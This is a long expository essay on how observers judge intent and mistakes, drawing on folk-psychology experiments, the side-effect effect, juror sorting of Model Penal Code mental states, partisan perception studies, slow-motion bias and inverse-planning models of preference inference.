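Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated the study with 46 people and then with 817, and agreement was again high. Some participants judged the behaviors from the point of view of the person doing them and others from that of an observer. Those who took the actor's perspective rated the behaviors as more intentional on average. They were only adopting a perspective, so the result does not measure target agreement. But if people see their own acts as more deliberate than onlookers do, observers could agree closely with each other while attributing less intention than the target would claim.

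### What people mean by "intentionally"

About half of Malle and Knobe's raters first read that a person acts intentionally when she has a reason for what she does and chooses to do it. This definition had no effect on how much the raters agreed, and the 2022 replications found no evidence that it changed the ratings. Malle and Nelson conclude that people already share a concept of intentional action and use it without prompting.

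People agree much less when they define acting intentionally than when they judge particular cases. Malle and Knobe asked 159 students what it means to say that somebody did something intentionally. Twenty gave only a synonym, such as "on purpose". Among the other definitions, 51 percent mentioned an intention or decision to act, 39 percent a belief about the act or its consequences, 27 percent a desire for an outcome, and 23 percent awareness of the act while performing it. Nobody mentioned all four, perhaps because the question didn't ask for a complete definition.

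A fifth component, skill, did not appear in the definitions. Malle and Knobe found it with a story about a novice at darts who hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try and then misses badly on his second. Most readers (77 percent) agreed that he wanted to hit it each time, but only 16 percent said that he hit it intentionally the first time. In another version, he also hits it on his second try, which is evidence of skill, and 55 percent of readers said that the first hit was intentional.

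In a more systematic experiment, 132 students read about David, who flips a coin to settle whether he and his friends will go to a movie. It lands on tails, which means they go. Malle and Knobe varied whether David wanted to see the movie, whether he knew what tails meant, and whether he could control how the coin landed. When he wanted to go and knew what tails meant, 81 percent of the students said that he tried to make the coin land on tails. Only 21 percent said so when he wanted to go but didn't know what tails meant, and 31 percent when he knew but didn't want to go. Most students did not think trying was enough to make the act intentional. When David wanted to go and knew what tails meant but could not control the coin, 3 percent said that he made it land on tails intentionally. When he also had the skill to control it, 76 percent said so.

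In the model that Malle and Knobe drew from these results, a desire and a belief lead to an intention, and the resulting act is intentional if the person also has the skill to perform it and is aware of what he is doing. The model predicts which way most people will lean, but the size of the majority varies a great deal. Observers agree almost completely when one of these components is plainly missing, but may hardly agree at all when the evidence for it is weak. Two students drawn at random would agree 94 percent of the time about whether David acted intentionally when he had no control over the coin, but only about half the time, no better than chance, about the novice who hit the triple 20 twice.

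### When the result is good or bad

Knobe complicated this model in 2003 with a story about a side effect. A chief executive makes a business decision purely for financial reasons, after hearing that it will also harm the environment. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports that 82 percent of people said he harmed the environment intentionally. In a version where the decision helps the environment, fewer than one in four said he helped it intentionally. The executive foresees the side effect in both stories and acts for the same reason, so the difference comes from whether the side effect is good or bad. Researchers call this the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

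Measuring how often observers agree would not reveal the effect, because agreement is similar in the two cases even though the majority gives opposite answers. Two people drawn at random agree 70 percent of the time about the harm and at least 62 percent of the time about the help.

In a companion paper, *Intentional action in folk psychology*, Knobe also argued that moral considerations can override the component of skill. According to Malle's *The Moral Dimension of Intentionality Judgments*, Knobe found that people overlook an agent's skill when an action has moral consequences, but consider it in an almost identical neutral case. Someone who denies that the novice hit the triple 20 intentionally might therefore say that a person who killed someone with an equally lucky shot did so intentionally. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat Knobe's study, by Cova and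 colleagues in 2018, which succeeded.

When people judge whether someone caused harm on purpose, they consider his attitude toward the harm as well as the harm itself. *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) describes an experiment by Guglielmo and Malle with two versions of the harmful executive. In one, he says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment, and 82 percent of participants said he harmed it intentionally. In the other, he calls the possible harm unfortunate but puts profit first, and 40 percent said he harmed it intentionally. He does the same damage for the same money in both versions, so participants were responding to his attitude. They also agreed less about the regretful executive, since two participants chosen at random would give the same answer only 52 percent of the time.

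Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what the effect shows. The review *The Knobe Effect* divides the explanations into those that appeal to the concept of intentional action and those that do not. People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Knobe and Burra's *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* argues that people seem to decide whether someone had an intention from what they believe about his psychological state. When they decide whether he acted intentionally, they also consider whether the behavior was good or bad.

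Two observers could agree on everything the executive believed and wanted, yet disagree about whether he acted intentionally because they disagree about whether the result was bad. People with different political loyalties might often disagree in this way. If moral evaluation is part of the concept of intentional action, neither observer has misread him, but if it is a distortion, at least one has made a mistake that a more careful question might correct. Attributions of intention sometimes depend on the observer's morals as well as the target's mind, so a high level of agreement may partly reflect shared morals.

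### The check and the good deed

Attributions also change with how abstractly someone describes the act. Monroe and colleagues told 56 students, nearly all of them women, about a rich businessman who gives $10 million to a school system that serves poor children. In one version, he decides to donate on his own. In the other, a group calling itself the Radical Socialists has broken into his house and threatened to kill him unless he donates. The students rated how intentional six acts were on a scale from 1 to 7. Three were concrete (calling his accountant, meeting school officials and writing the check) and three were abstract (helping the children, giving to charity and doing a good deed).

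| | Free choice: average | Free choice: standard deviation | Death threat: average | Death threat: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete acts | 6.2 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Abstract acts | 5.7 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

When the businessman chose freely, how the act was described made little difference. Under threat, most students still thought that he wrote the check intentionally, but not that he helped the children intentionally. Monroe and colleagues attribute this to readers assuming that a threatened man wants to stay alive, a motive that does not match the goal of helping children. Readers can see writing a check as intentional without knowing why he did it. The researchers expected the threat to have little effect on ratings of the concrete acts, but it lowered those too, by 1.4 points.

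The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread, doubled for the concrete acts when there was a threat. Students disagreed more about whether a man writes a check intentionally when someone will kill him if he doesn't. An observer who says the businessman acted intentionally may not contradict one who says he didn't, if the first is thinking of the check and the second of the children. Researchers can prevent this confusion by asking everyone about the same description, but their agreement figures then apply only to that description.

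### The law's four guilty states of mind

In a criminal trial, jurors have to attribute a state of mind to a stranger whose act they did not see, and their answer may determine which crime he committed. Most American states have adopted or borrowed from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics, published in 1962. For crimes that involve causing a result, such as a death, the code distinguishes four guilty states of mind:

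- A person acts purposely if causing the result is his conscious aim.
- He acts knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it.
- He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of causing it.
- He acts negligently if he should be aware of such a risk.

Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, use the example of a hunter to distinguish knowing from reckless killing. A hunter who shoots at a bird over somebody's head and kills the person is reckless. If he shoots through the person to hit the bird, he kills knowingly, because he can be practically certain the person will die even though he doesn't want that. Under the Model Penal Code, a knowing killing is murder and a reckless one is usually manslaughter. In many states, a knowing killing can bring decades in prison and a reckless one as little as probation.

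Malle and Nelson argued that the law should use words like "intention" as ordinary people do, because a slightly different legal definition will interfere with a concept jurors already have. They expected less trouble with concepts that the law has newly formed, including recklessness and negligence. Lacey had earlier doubted that people share a settled meaning of "intention", because juries repeatedly ask judges to explain it. Malle and Nelson replied that people rarely ask for this outside court, so the requests may reflect confusing law more than disagreement about ordinary language.

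The few early experiments on the code's categories had conflicting results. In 1992, Severance and colleagues found that 46 students could reliably distinguish only intent from negligence, and that legal definitions did not help them with the states in between. Robinson and Darley found that people punished each more culpable state more severely, as the code assumes. But their participants read all the versions of a story together, which made the differences obvious, whereas a juror sees only one version and can't compare it with others.

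### Matching a stated thought to a legal category

Shen and colleagues wrote 150 stories so that nobody had to read the same one twice. The stories covered 30 situations in which a man named John causes harm, ranging from trivial damage to death. In one, he drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Each situation had five versions, one for each of four guilty states of mind and one in which John was blameless. Each story had three sentences, and only the middle one differed between versions. It stated what John was thinking, for instance that he was aware of a substantial risk that cyclists would hit the planks. The researchers rotated five phrases for each state of mind so that readers could not learn to recognize it from a single repeated phrase.

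Nine professors of criminal law read all 150 stories and chose the category each story was written to fit 84 percent of the time, or more than 90 percent excluding one outlier. Then 201 lay people each sorted 30 stories, one from each situation, with the legal definitions in front of them. They chose the intended category for 78 percent of the purposeful acts and 88 percent of the blameless ones, but for only 50 percent of the knowing acts, 40 percent of the reckless ones and 48 percent of the negligent ones. Random guessing would have given 20 percent.

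These percentages measure how often people matched a category that the researchers had assigned. John is invented, so his only state of mind is the one given explicitly in the text. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real jurors don't get evidence of this kind, because no witness testifies that a defendant was "consciously aware of a substantial risk." The task largely involves matching a phrase to a definition, so people who did poorly may have understood John's state of mind but misunderstood the law.

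The distribution of wrong answers gives an estimate of observer agreement. In *The Language of Mens Rea*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) published the full set of answers from 2011 beside those from a new experiment with reworded definitions. Each agreement figure below is the chance that two people gave the same answer, calculated by adding up the chances that both gave each possible answer. The figures are minimums because they pool all the stories in a category.

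| John's assigned state of mind | Matched it, 2011 | Two people agree, 2011 | Matched it, reworded | Two people agree, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | 63% | 81% | 67% |
| Knowing | 50% | 36% | 53% | 37% |
| Reckless | 40% | 35% | 47% | 36% |
| Negligent | 48% | 35% | 63% | 44% |
| Blameless | 88% | 78% | 78% | 63% |
| Average | 61% | 50% | 64% | 50% |

In 2011, two people agreed about half the time, a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.37. For the reckless stories, 42 percent of answers were "knowing" and 40 percent "reckless", so the most common answer was wrong. Of twelve jurors drawn from these participants, about five would call a reckless John knowing, five would call him reckless, and two would choose something else. A larger jury would not bring the answer closer to the assigned category. Recklessness was the hardest category, although Malle and Nelson had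 expected jurors to learn new legal concepts without much interference from old ones.

### Better wording

The 2011 definitions may have made the task harder than necessary. They defined a reckless person as someone who "consciously disregards" a risk, which could suggest that a knowing person does not, although he disregards an even greater one. In 2014, Ginther and colleagues removed that phrase and the word "unjustified", leaving the size of the risk as the main difference between recklessness and knowledge. People then matched the assigned category more often for reckless and negligent acts but less often for blameless ones. The average match rose by about four percentage points, while the estimated agreement between two people stayed at 50 percent.

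Changing the stories had a larger effect. The researchers took nine situations in which people had found it easier to tell knowing from reckless, and compared different ways of stating John's thoughts. When John realized that harm was "very likely" but decided to act anyway, 42 percent of readers called him reckless, compared with 70 percent when he realized only that there was "some risk". Many readers who seemed wrong in 2011 may have reasonably thought that someone who considers harm very likely is close to knowing that it will happen. The code does not define what probability counts as practically certain, and Ginther and colleagues admit that their line between the categories is debatable.

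Readers who could tell knowing acts from reckless ones still did not punish them differently. With the reworded definitions, average punishments on a scale from 0 to 9 were 5.7 for purposeful acts, 4.9 for knowing, 4.8 for reckless, 3.4 for negligent and 1.4 for blameless. Improving the descriptions of recklessness did not widen the gap between knowing and reckless either. People seem to see little moral difference between the two when the issue is the harm someone causes, which may be one reason they find the legal distinction hard to use.

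Other people also use the word "intentionally" for acts that are less than purposeful on the code's scale. Ginther and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Mueller, Solan and Darley about an employer who sends a workman to do an emergency repair, during which the workman is electrocuted. Even when the employer had estimated the chance of injury at only 3 percent, 35 percent of participants said that the employer acted intentionally.

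### Inferring what John knew

The 2018 experiments were more like a trial, because readers had to infer John's state of mind from the circumstances. They also concerned a different kind of question, whether John knew some fact that made his conduct criminal. The nine offenses included receiving stolen goods, selling alcohol to a minor and carrying drugs across a border. Purpose rarely applies to facts of this kind, so readers chose among the other three guilty states and blamelessness.

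In the clearest version of the drug story, John opens a duffel bag that contains drugs, looks inside and puts it in the trunk of his car. In a second version, his uncle, who spends time with drug dealers, pays him $100 to take a bag across the border. John's sister doubts it is a birthday present, and the uncle winks and says it's just coffee. In a third, the uncle hands over a giftwrapped package and says it is a present for a friend. In the last, John tries to avoid his uncle, who hides cocaine in the car while John is asleep.

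Across all nine offenses, 81 percent of readers chose "knowing" for the clearest cases and 74 percent chose "blameless" for the innocent ones. When John only had strong grounds for suspicion, 28 percent said that he knew, 40 percent that he was reckless and 30 percent that he was negligent. Two randomly chosen readers would agree about such a case around 33 percent of the time, about as often as if each had picked one of those three answers at random. Ginther and colleagues thought recklessness fit best but considered all three answers plausible, so we cannot conclude from these figures that anyone was mistaken. Across all four kinds of story, agreement is about 49 percent, or 0.32 after correction for chance. This is close to the 2011 result, even though readers now had one fewer option.

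The researchers then added a sentence stating John's thoughts. When the suspicious stories said that John knew or realized the truth, 67 percent of readers chose "knowing". The other third did not, despite the narrator's statement, perhaps because the surrounding details suggested a weaker mental state. When the stories said that John thought there was a good chance, 58 percent chose "reckless".

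Readers agreed more about guilt than about what John was thinking. Under a law that did not mention state of mind, 82 percent convicted the reckless John, who thought there was a good chance, and 88 percent convicted the John who knew. Two readers would agree on the verdict for the reckless John 70 percent of the time, but on his state of mind only 43 percent. Part of that gap arises because a verdict has just two options.

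The participants should have acquitted far more often when the law required knowledge. The researchers put the word "knowingly" in bold in the statute and defined it underneath, but 81 percent still convicted the reckless John. In a final experiment, participants gave a verdict on the same stories and then classified John's state of mind. Of these participants, 33 percent said that he knew, compared with 18 percent of those who classified his state of mind without being told what the law required. Ginther and colleagues think that people may unconsciously infer knowledge when they need it to convict someone they consider blameworthy. This would resemble the side-effect effect, in which moral judgment also influences what people say about someone's state of mind.

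But that can explain only some of the convictions. If people in the final experiment convicted as often as those in the one before it, at least 48 percent of them found John guilty of knowingly breaking the law and then said he didn't know. They may have deliberately ignored the requirement or not noticed it. The experiments also left out the instruction to convict only if the evidence removes reasonable doubt, which would probably make real jurors more cautious.

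## When observers with different loyalties watch the same event

Readers of the stories about John had no reason to take sides. Outside the laboratory, observers often know which side the person they are judging is on. In 1954 Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril studied how students at Dartmouth and Princeton interpreted a football game between their colleges. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, students' views of whether a penalty call was correct depended partly on whether it went against their own team.

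### One protest, two causes

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *'They Saw a Protest'*, modeled an experiment on the football study. Participants played jurors in a lawsuit that protesters had brought against the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said that the protesters had threatened people and blocked their way into a building. The protesters said that they had only argued passionately. Participants watched a video of the protest, reported what they saw, and decided whether the protesters had broken a particular law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that law prohibited intentionally obstructing, intimidating or threatening anyone entering or leaving.

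Everyone saw the same video, but the researchers told half of the participants that it showed a protest against abortion outside a clinic. They told the other half that it showed a protest outside a campus recruitment center against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that barred openly gay people from the US military. No stock footage could pass for both, because the two kinds of protester tend to look very different. The researchers instead cut the video from 90 minutes of footage of a visit to Cambridge, Massachusetts, by the Westboro Baptist Church, which preaches against gay people and drew crowds of counterdemonstrators there. They checked with a group of judges and lawyers that viewers would believe either story.

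Kahan's team sorts people by their answers to two sets of questions. Hierarchical people think rights and duties should depend on things like sex, class and lineage, and egalitarian people reject this. Individualists want people to look after themselves, while communitarians put the needs of the group first. The table gives the share of each group who said the protesters blocked pedestrians.

| Viewers | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment center |
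|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian individualists | 76% | 45% |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchical individualists | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 56% | 35% |

What viewers were told about the cause changed the share reporting blocking by 21 to 35 percentage points in every group, but the share rose in some groups and fell in others. If the four groups were equally large, 58 percent of all viewers would have reported blocking at the clinic and 59 percent at the recruitment center, so the cause would have appeared to make no difference overall. Two hierarchical individualists who thought they were watching the recruitment center would agree 72 percent of the time. A hierarchical individualist and an egalitarian communitarian would agree only 40 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent expected if both answered at random. These two groups were just six points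 apart when they thought they were watching a clinic, so people with opposed outlooks did not always give sharply different reports.

These people may not have seen different things. "Blocked" is a vague word, and someone who thinks a pedestrian could easily have walked around a protester may use it differently from someone who thinks the pedestrian shouldn't have had to. Others may have given the answer that helped their side. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because participants also split over more concrete questions, such as whether protesters "screamed in the face" of pedestrians. But the experiment can't establish whether people honestly reported what they saw.

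### A chase that most people saw the same way

The researchers in the protest experiment chose a video that would fit two stories, whereas *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (Kahan, Hoffman and Braman, 2009) used a police-chase video that the US Supreme Court had declared unambiguous. In 2001, police near Atlanta recorded Victor Harris driving at 73 miles an hour in a 55 zone. He refused to stop, and about six minutes and nine miles later, officer Timothy Scott deliberately rammed his car. The crash left Harris paralyzed from the neck down, and he sued.

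After watching the film from the police cars, eight of the nine justices ruled that no reasonable jury could believe Harris's version of events. They put the film on the court's website so that the public could judge. The ninth, Justice Stevens, thought the same film confirmed the lower courts' findings in Harris's favor.

Kahan and his two co-authors showed the film to about 1,350 American adults, who judged danger, blame and justification. The researchers did not ask about intent, since both sides agreed that Scott rammed the car on purpose and the instructions said so. About 75 percent of participants agreed that the danger from Harris's driving justified Scott's decision, and 74 percent thought Harris more to blame than the police for the risk to the public. They were much more divided about whether the pursuit was worth the danger, and 45 percent thought it was not.

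The quarter of people who disagreed with the court differed from the rest in race and politics. On a scale from 1 to 6 for whether the force was justified, white participants averaged 4.55 and Black participants 3.51. Republicans averaged 4.82 and Democrats 4.07. Stevens had suggested that older people would find the driving less dangerous because they had learned to overtake on dark two-lane roads, but older participants did not.

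Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how imaginary jurors who combined several of these characteristics would answer. Ron is a rich, very conservative white man from Arizona with strongly hierarchical and individualist views. The model predicts that 87 percent of people like him would call the force justified. The figure is 36 percent for people like Linda, a Black liberal Democrat from Pennsylvania who earns about $25,000 a year, and 42 percent for people like Bernie, a white liberal professor in the Northeast.

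Ron and Linda make the country look more neatly divided than it is, because few jurors would combine so many characteristics that push opinion in one direction. All the characteristics in the model, including race, income, region, party and worldview, together explain only about 11 percent of the variation in people's underlying opinion of the force. Even two people with Linda's profile would agree only about 54 percent of the time.

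### Why group differences survive averaging

A factor responsible for a tenth of the variation makes little difference to a prediction about one observer, but it matters for the average of many observers because averaging removes the other nine tenths.

The Spearman-Brown formula divides each rating into a part that all observers share and a part specific to the individual observer. Differences in loyalty add a third part, which members of the same group share and which averaging does not shrink. In the average rating of a large panel, this third part approaches the average of the groups' values, weighted by the number of panel members from each group.

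For example, Republicans and Democrats who rated the car chase differed by 0.75 points on the force question, while individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.6. A randomly chosen Republican would be more favorable to the officer than a randomly chosen Democrat only about 63 percent of the time (on a rough calculation that ignores ties). But the average of 100 Republicans would be more favorable than the average of 100 Democrats more than 99 percent of the time. Adding observers makes the difference between the groups easier to see but doesn't reduce it.

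Averaging the judgments of a mixed panel does not resolve the difference, because the result depends on who is on the panel. In a large panel of hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians who think they are watching the recruitment center, 71 percent will report blocking if three quarters are hierarchical individualists, but only 47 percent will if three quarters are egalitarian communitarians. The majority verdict changes even though the video is the same. Two such panels with the same mix would agree closely, so the average would be highly reliable in either case, and that reliability would not reveal that the result depends on the mix.

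Individual variation and consistent differences between groups can produce the same overall rate. To distinguish them, researchers have to record who the observers are and compare the groups, ideally on more than one target. In the protest experiment, a researcher who used only the clinic story might have concluded that egalitarian individualists are generally quick to see obstruction, but their judgments of the recruitment center story show that it depends on who is protesting.

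### Slow motion

The way an event is presented can also change what observers attribute, even when their loyalties don't differ. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a real murder and broadcasts of violent contact in professional American football. People who watched in slow motion judged the acts more intentional than people who watched at normal speed, partly because slow motion made them feel that the person had more time to think before acting. They still felt this when they knew how much time had really passed, according to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*.

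In four more experiments with 2,737 people, showing both the slow-motion and normal-speed versions reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, according to results Bownds (2016) quotes in *Slow motion increases perceived intent*. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that people who saw the murder at both speeds were still just under twice as likely to vote for a first-degree murder conviction as those who saw it only at normal speed. The remaining bias matters because prosecutors in the murder case against a man named Lewis had argued that the jurors could not be biased, since they had seen both versions, as WTTW News explains in *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds*.

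A modest effect on individual jurors can have a large effect on juries that must be unanimous. Suppose, with invented figures, that slow motion raises each juror's chance of favoring a murder conviction from 76 to 85 percent. The share of twelve-person juries that unanimously favor conviction before deliberating would rise from about 4 percent (0.76¹²) to about 14 percent (0.85¹²).

Slow motion can therefore make observers agree more without revealing anything more about what the target intended. If 60 percent of viewers call a tackle deliberate at normal speed and 80 percent do so in slow motion, the chance that two viewers agree rises from 52 to 68 percent. Nobody knows which speed gives the more accurate answer, because the researchers had no independent record of what the murderer or the football players intended. But the player's intention was the same at both speeds, so at least one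 set of judgments must be inaccurate.

Studies of soccer referees have produced mixed results. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, referees who watched slow-motion clips were more likely to choose a severe punishment, and the effect was clear for high-impact tackles. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* found no significant difference in how much intent elite officials saw in slow motion and at normal speed. The second study asked directly about intent. The first recorded which card the referee would show, and a referee may punish a tackle more severely because it looks more dangerous. Elite officials, unlike jurors, also have long practice at this kind of judgment.

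### Harm by a political opponent

In the side-effect effect, people's disapproval of an outcome changes whether they call it intentional. Disapproval of a person can similarly change how people judge him. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, describe an experiment by Alicke in which a driver causes an accident while speeding. People judged him more reckless or selfish if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present, though he drove the same way in both versions.

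Staples and Plaks (2024), in *Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent*, tested whether membership of a disliked group is enough to change how harshly people judge someone. Across two studies, 1,451 people read about someone who caused a death. The researchers separately varied the actor's distal intent, a focus on the victim's death, and proximal intent, a focus on the act that causes it. For example, a man who wants his rival dead and accidentally runs him over while distracted by that thought has distal intent but not proximal intent. The first study also varied the actor's race, and the second varied the actor's politics. In the second, Staples and Plaks expected liberals and conservatives to judge an actor from the opposing side more harshly.

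Participants condemned an actor from a stigmatized group if he had either kind of intent, but condemned an actor from a less stigmatized group only if he had both. Staples and Plaks call this a sliding threshold. A liberal and a conservative who both apply such a threshold would disagree about nearly every ambiguous act with a political side, and each would think the other was making excuses.

Group membership also affects which motive people attribute. Kupfer and colleagues cite work by Waytz and others in which people explained their own side's aggression by love for their group and the other side's by hatred. This lowers target agreement, because each side attributes to the other a motive that the other would deny, even though observers on the same side may agree perfectly about what that motive is.

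These tendencies also vary within groups. *Social identity complexity mitigates outgroup derogation in moral judgment* (Loustau, Padilla Fong and Young, 2025) reports that earlier research found more bias in people who identify more strongly with their group. A panel of committed partisans would therefore probably be more divided than a panel of people who merely vote for the same parties.

### Whether clear evidence closes the gap

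If loyalty affects judgments only where the evidence is ambiguous, observers should agree more when the evidence of intent is clearer. Staples and Plaks found some support for this, because participants condemned actors from both groups when the actor had both kinds of intent. Ambiguity also matters when politics is not involved. In *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) describe short sentences about acts that somebody could do on purpose or by accident. Almost nobody reads "She burnt the meal" as intentional, and almost everybody reads "She averted her eyes" that way. For the 12 most ambiguous sentences, such as "She kicked the dog", between 27 and 69 percent of readers imagined an intentional act. On these sentences, students who believed more in conspiracy theories gave slightly more intentional readings, with a correlation of 0.22.

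Some questions about the car chase were closer than others to what the film showed, which allows another comparison. The figures are differences between groups' average answers on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Statement | Black and white | Democrats and Republicans | Egalitarians and hierarchs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| The force was justified | 1.04 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
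| The chase was not worth the danger | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Political and cultural groups disagreed much less about the danger, which viewers could see, than about whether the chase was worthwhile, which no film could show. Racial groups also disagreed less about the danger, but the drop was smaller. Better evidence may therefore help people agree on the factual part of a judgment but not on the part that depends on values. Judgments of intent can contain both parts, as in the side-effect effect.

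Film can be ambiguous evidence, though. In *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?*, Sommers compared people who watched real footage of a confrontation between a police officer and a citizen with people who read either two conflicting accounts of it, a neutral account, or only the officer's account. Participants' prior attitudes to the police affected their judgments of the officer in all four conditions, and the size of this effect did not differ significantly between conditions. Watching the video also made people who identified strongly with the police more confident in their judgments.

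Sommers deliberately left out cases in which a video exposes a lie. In 2015, Michael Slager, a police officer in South Carolina, shot Walter Scott and said he had feared for his life. A passerby's video showed that Scott was 15 to 20 feet away and running from Slager when Slager fired. Other police officers did not support Slager as they usually do, and prosecutors soon charged him with murder. Strong enough evidence can apparently overcome loyalty, but a case like this needs little interpretation.

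Evidence in a target's favor seems to have less effect. In the study with political actors, Staples and Plaks found that participants condemned the more stigmatized actor even when he had neither kind of intent, although that story was as clear as the one in which he had both. Monroe and Malle found something similar in the sixth study of a 2019 paper, as summarized by Kupfer and colleagues. Strong American partisans blamed a wrongdoer less after learning that he or she had acted by accident, or on purpose but for a good reason such as self-defense, but the reduction was smaller when the wrongdoer belonged to the other party. The partisans were told the excuse explicitly, so they were not guessing at missing information.

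## Deciding whether a choice was a mistake

An observer who calls someone's choice a mistake is saying that the person wanted something else. Observers can usually treat a choice as evidence of what the person wanted, but to call it a mistake they have to discount that evidence and rely on something else. Economists mostly avoid this problem by assuming that people prefer what they choose. The economist Kirby Nielsen said in an article from Caltech that it "sounds crazy" to tell someone who picks apples over oranges that she really likes oranges more.

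Suppose Carl is on a diet. He can walk home through a park or, a little faster, along a street with a doughnut shop. One evening he takes the street, goes into the shop and buys a doughnut. His friends have three explanations:

- Carl has changed his mind, and now cares more about doughnuts than about losing weight.
- Carl gave in to temptation. He still cares more about losing weight and took the street because it was quicker, but couldn't resist when he reached the shop.
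- Carl has a false belief. He cares more about losing weight, but thinks that this shop's baked doughnuts have hardly any calories.

All three explanations predict the same route and the same purchase, and seeing Carl do it again the next evening would do little to show which is right. Buying the doughnut was a mistake only if he gave in to temptation or had a false belief. The explanations also call for different kinds of help. A friend who thinks Carl has changed his mind should leave him alone, one who thinks he was weak should suggest the park, and one who thinks he was misinformed should tell him about the calories. Carl's walk is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's general result that behavior alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from how they fail to get it.

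### A model that allows for temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that weighs explanations like these against each other. It represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. A higher k means a more impatient agent.

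Suppose Carl values a doughnut at 6 and getting home with his diet intact at 10, and k is 1. The shop is five steps from his office and his home is eight. At the office, the doughnut is worth 6/6 = 1.0 to him and keeping to his diet is worth 10/9 = 1.1, so he sets off planning to go straight home. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6, but home is still three steps away, so keeping to his diet is worth only 10/4 = 2.5. He buys the doughnut, even though his undiscounted values are still 6 and 10.

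Evans and colleagues call an agent naive if it doesn't foresee this reversal and sophisticated if it does. A sophisticated Carl would walk through the park. Each agent in the model has a value for every destination, beliefs about which places are open, a discount rate, some randomness in its choices, and a type (naive, sophisticated, or not discounting at all). The model applies Bayes' rule to all of these together, so it infers preferences, beliefs and biases from the same few steps the agent takes.

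On one of their maps, a person takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, but turns aside near the end and eats at a doughnut shop. Another branch of the same shop was slightly closer to his starting point, so the route makes little sense as a plan to buy a doughnut. If he knows the area, then under the model either his choices are very random or he is naive about temptation. In the second case, he must value the café more than the doughnut, or he wouldn't have headed for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. On another map, a person reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the tempting branch.

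Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same routes. In their first experiment, 120 people learned that the person knew the area, and they saw him go to the café twice before. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation was that he gave in to temptation on the first map and avoided it on the second.

In the second experiment, observers were not given the history or told that the person was well informed. Thirty-one people explained the first route in their own words and 40 explained the second, on a version of the map where a noodle shop along the way was closed. Temptation now ranked below false beliefs and ordinary preferences. People wrote that the person didn't know about the nearer branch, liked the farther one better, or had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The same three explanations ranked highest for the model and the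 observers, but this is a weak test because there were only four main categories.

The first experiment also gave people a list to choose from, so the history may not be the only reason that temptation did so well there. But it is reasonable for observers to consider history, because it shows what the person usually wants. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies has good evidence of a mistake. Observers can't get that knowledge from the choice itself, and those who know different things about Ben may disagree even if they all reason well.

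In the third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose a restaurant three times. He ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, when he took the longer route that avoids temptation. The model gave a 59 percent probability that he preferred the café, and 54 percent of the observers said he did. That is 27 people against 23, a split that could easily have happened if everyone had guessed, though Evans and colleagues describe it as a majority. Two observers drawn at random would agree 50 percent of the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

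The closeness of 54 and 59 is also weak evidence that people reason as the model does, because the model's 59 percent is one reasoner's confidence, while the 54 percent is a share of people. If every observer had been 59 percent confident and had given the likelier answer, all 50 would have chosen the café. The experiment does count against the idea that observers assume a person most values whatever he chooses most often, because then nobody would have chosen the café.

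Evans and colleagues judged their model against human observers because they assumed that people are expert at reading preferences in simple, familiar settings. But they list developing an alternative standard as a priority for further work.

### Goals behind flawed plans

People can sometimes infer a goal even from a plan that makes it unreachable. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) extended inverse planning to agents that plan only a few steps ahead, carry out those steps, and then plan again. These agents also occasionally make clumsy moves and may briefly confuse their goal with a similar one.

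In one puzzle, an agent has to collect one of three colored gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one scene, the agent heads for the red gem and uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needs, so it gets stuck at the second. As soon as it opened the first door, observers recognized that it wanted the red gem. An older model, which assumes good planning apart from random slips, increased the probability of the yellow gem because that was the only one the agent could still reach. In a second puzzle, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell words. When it stacked "paer", observers concluded that it was trying to spell "pear", while the older model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there.

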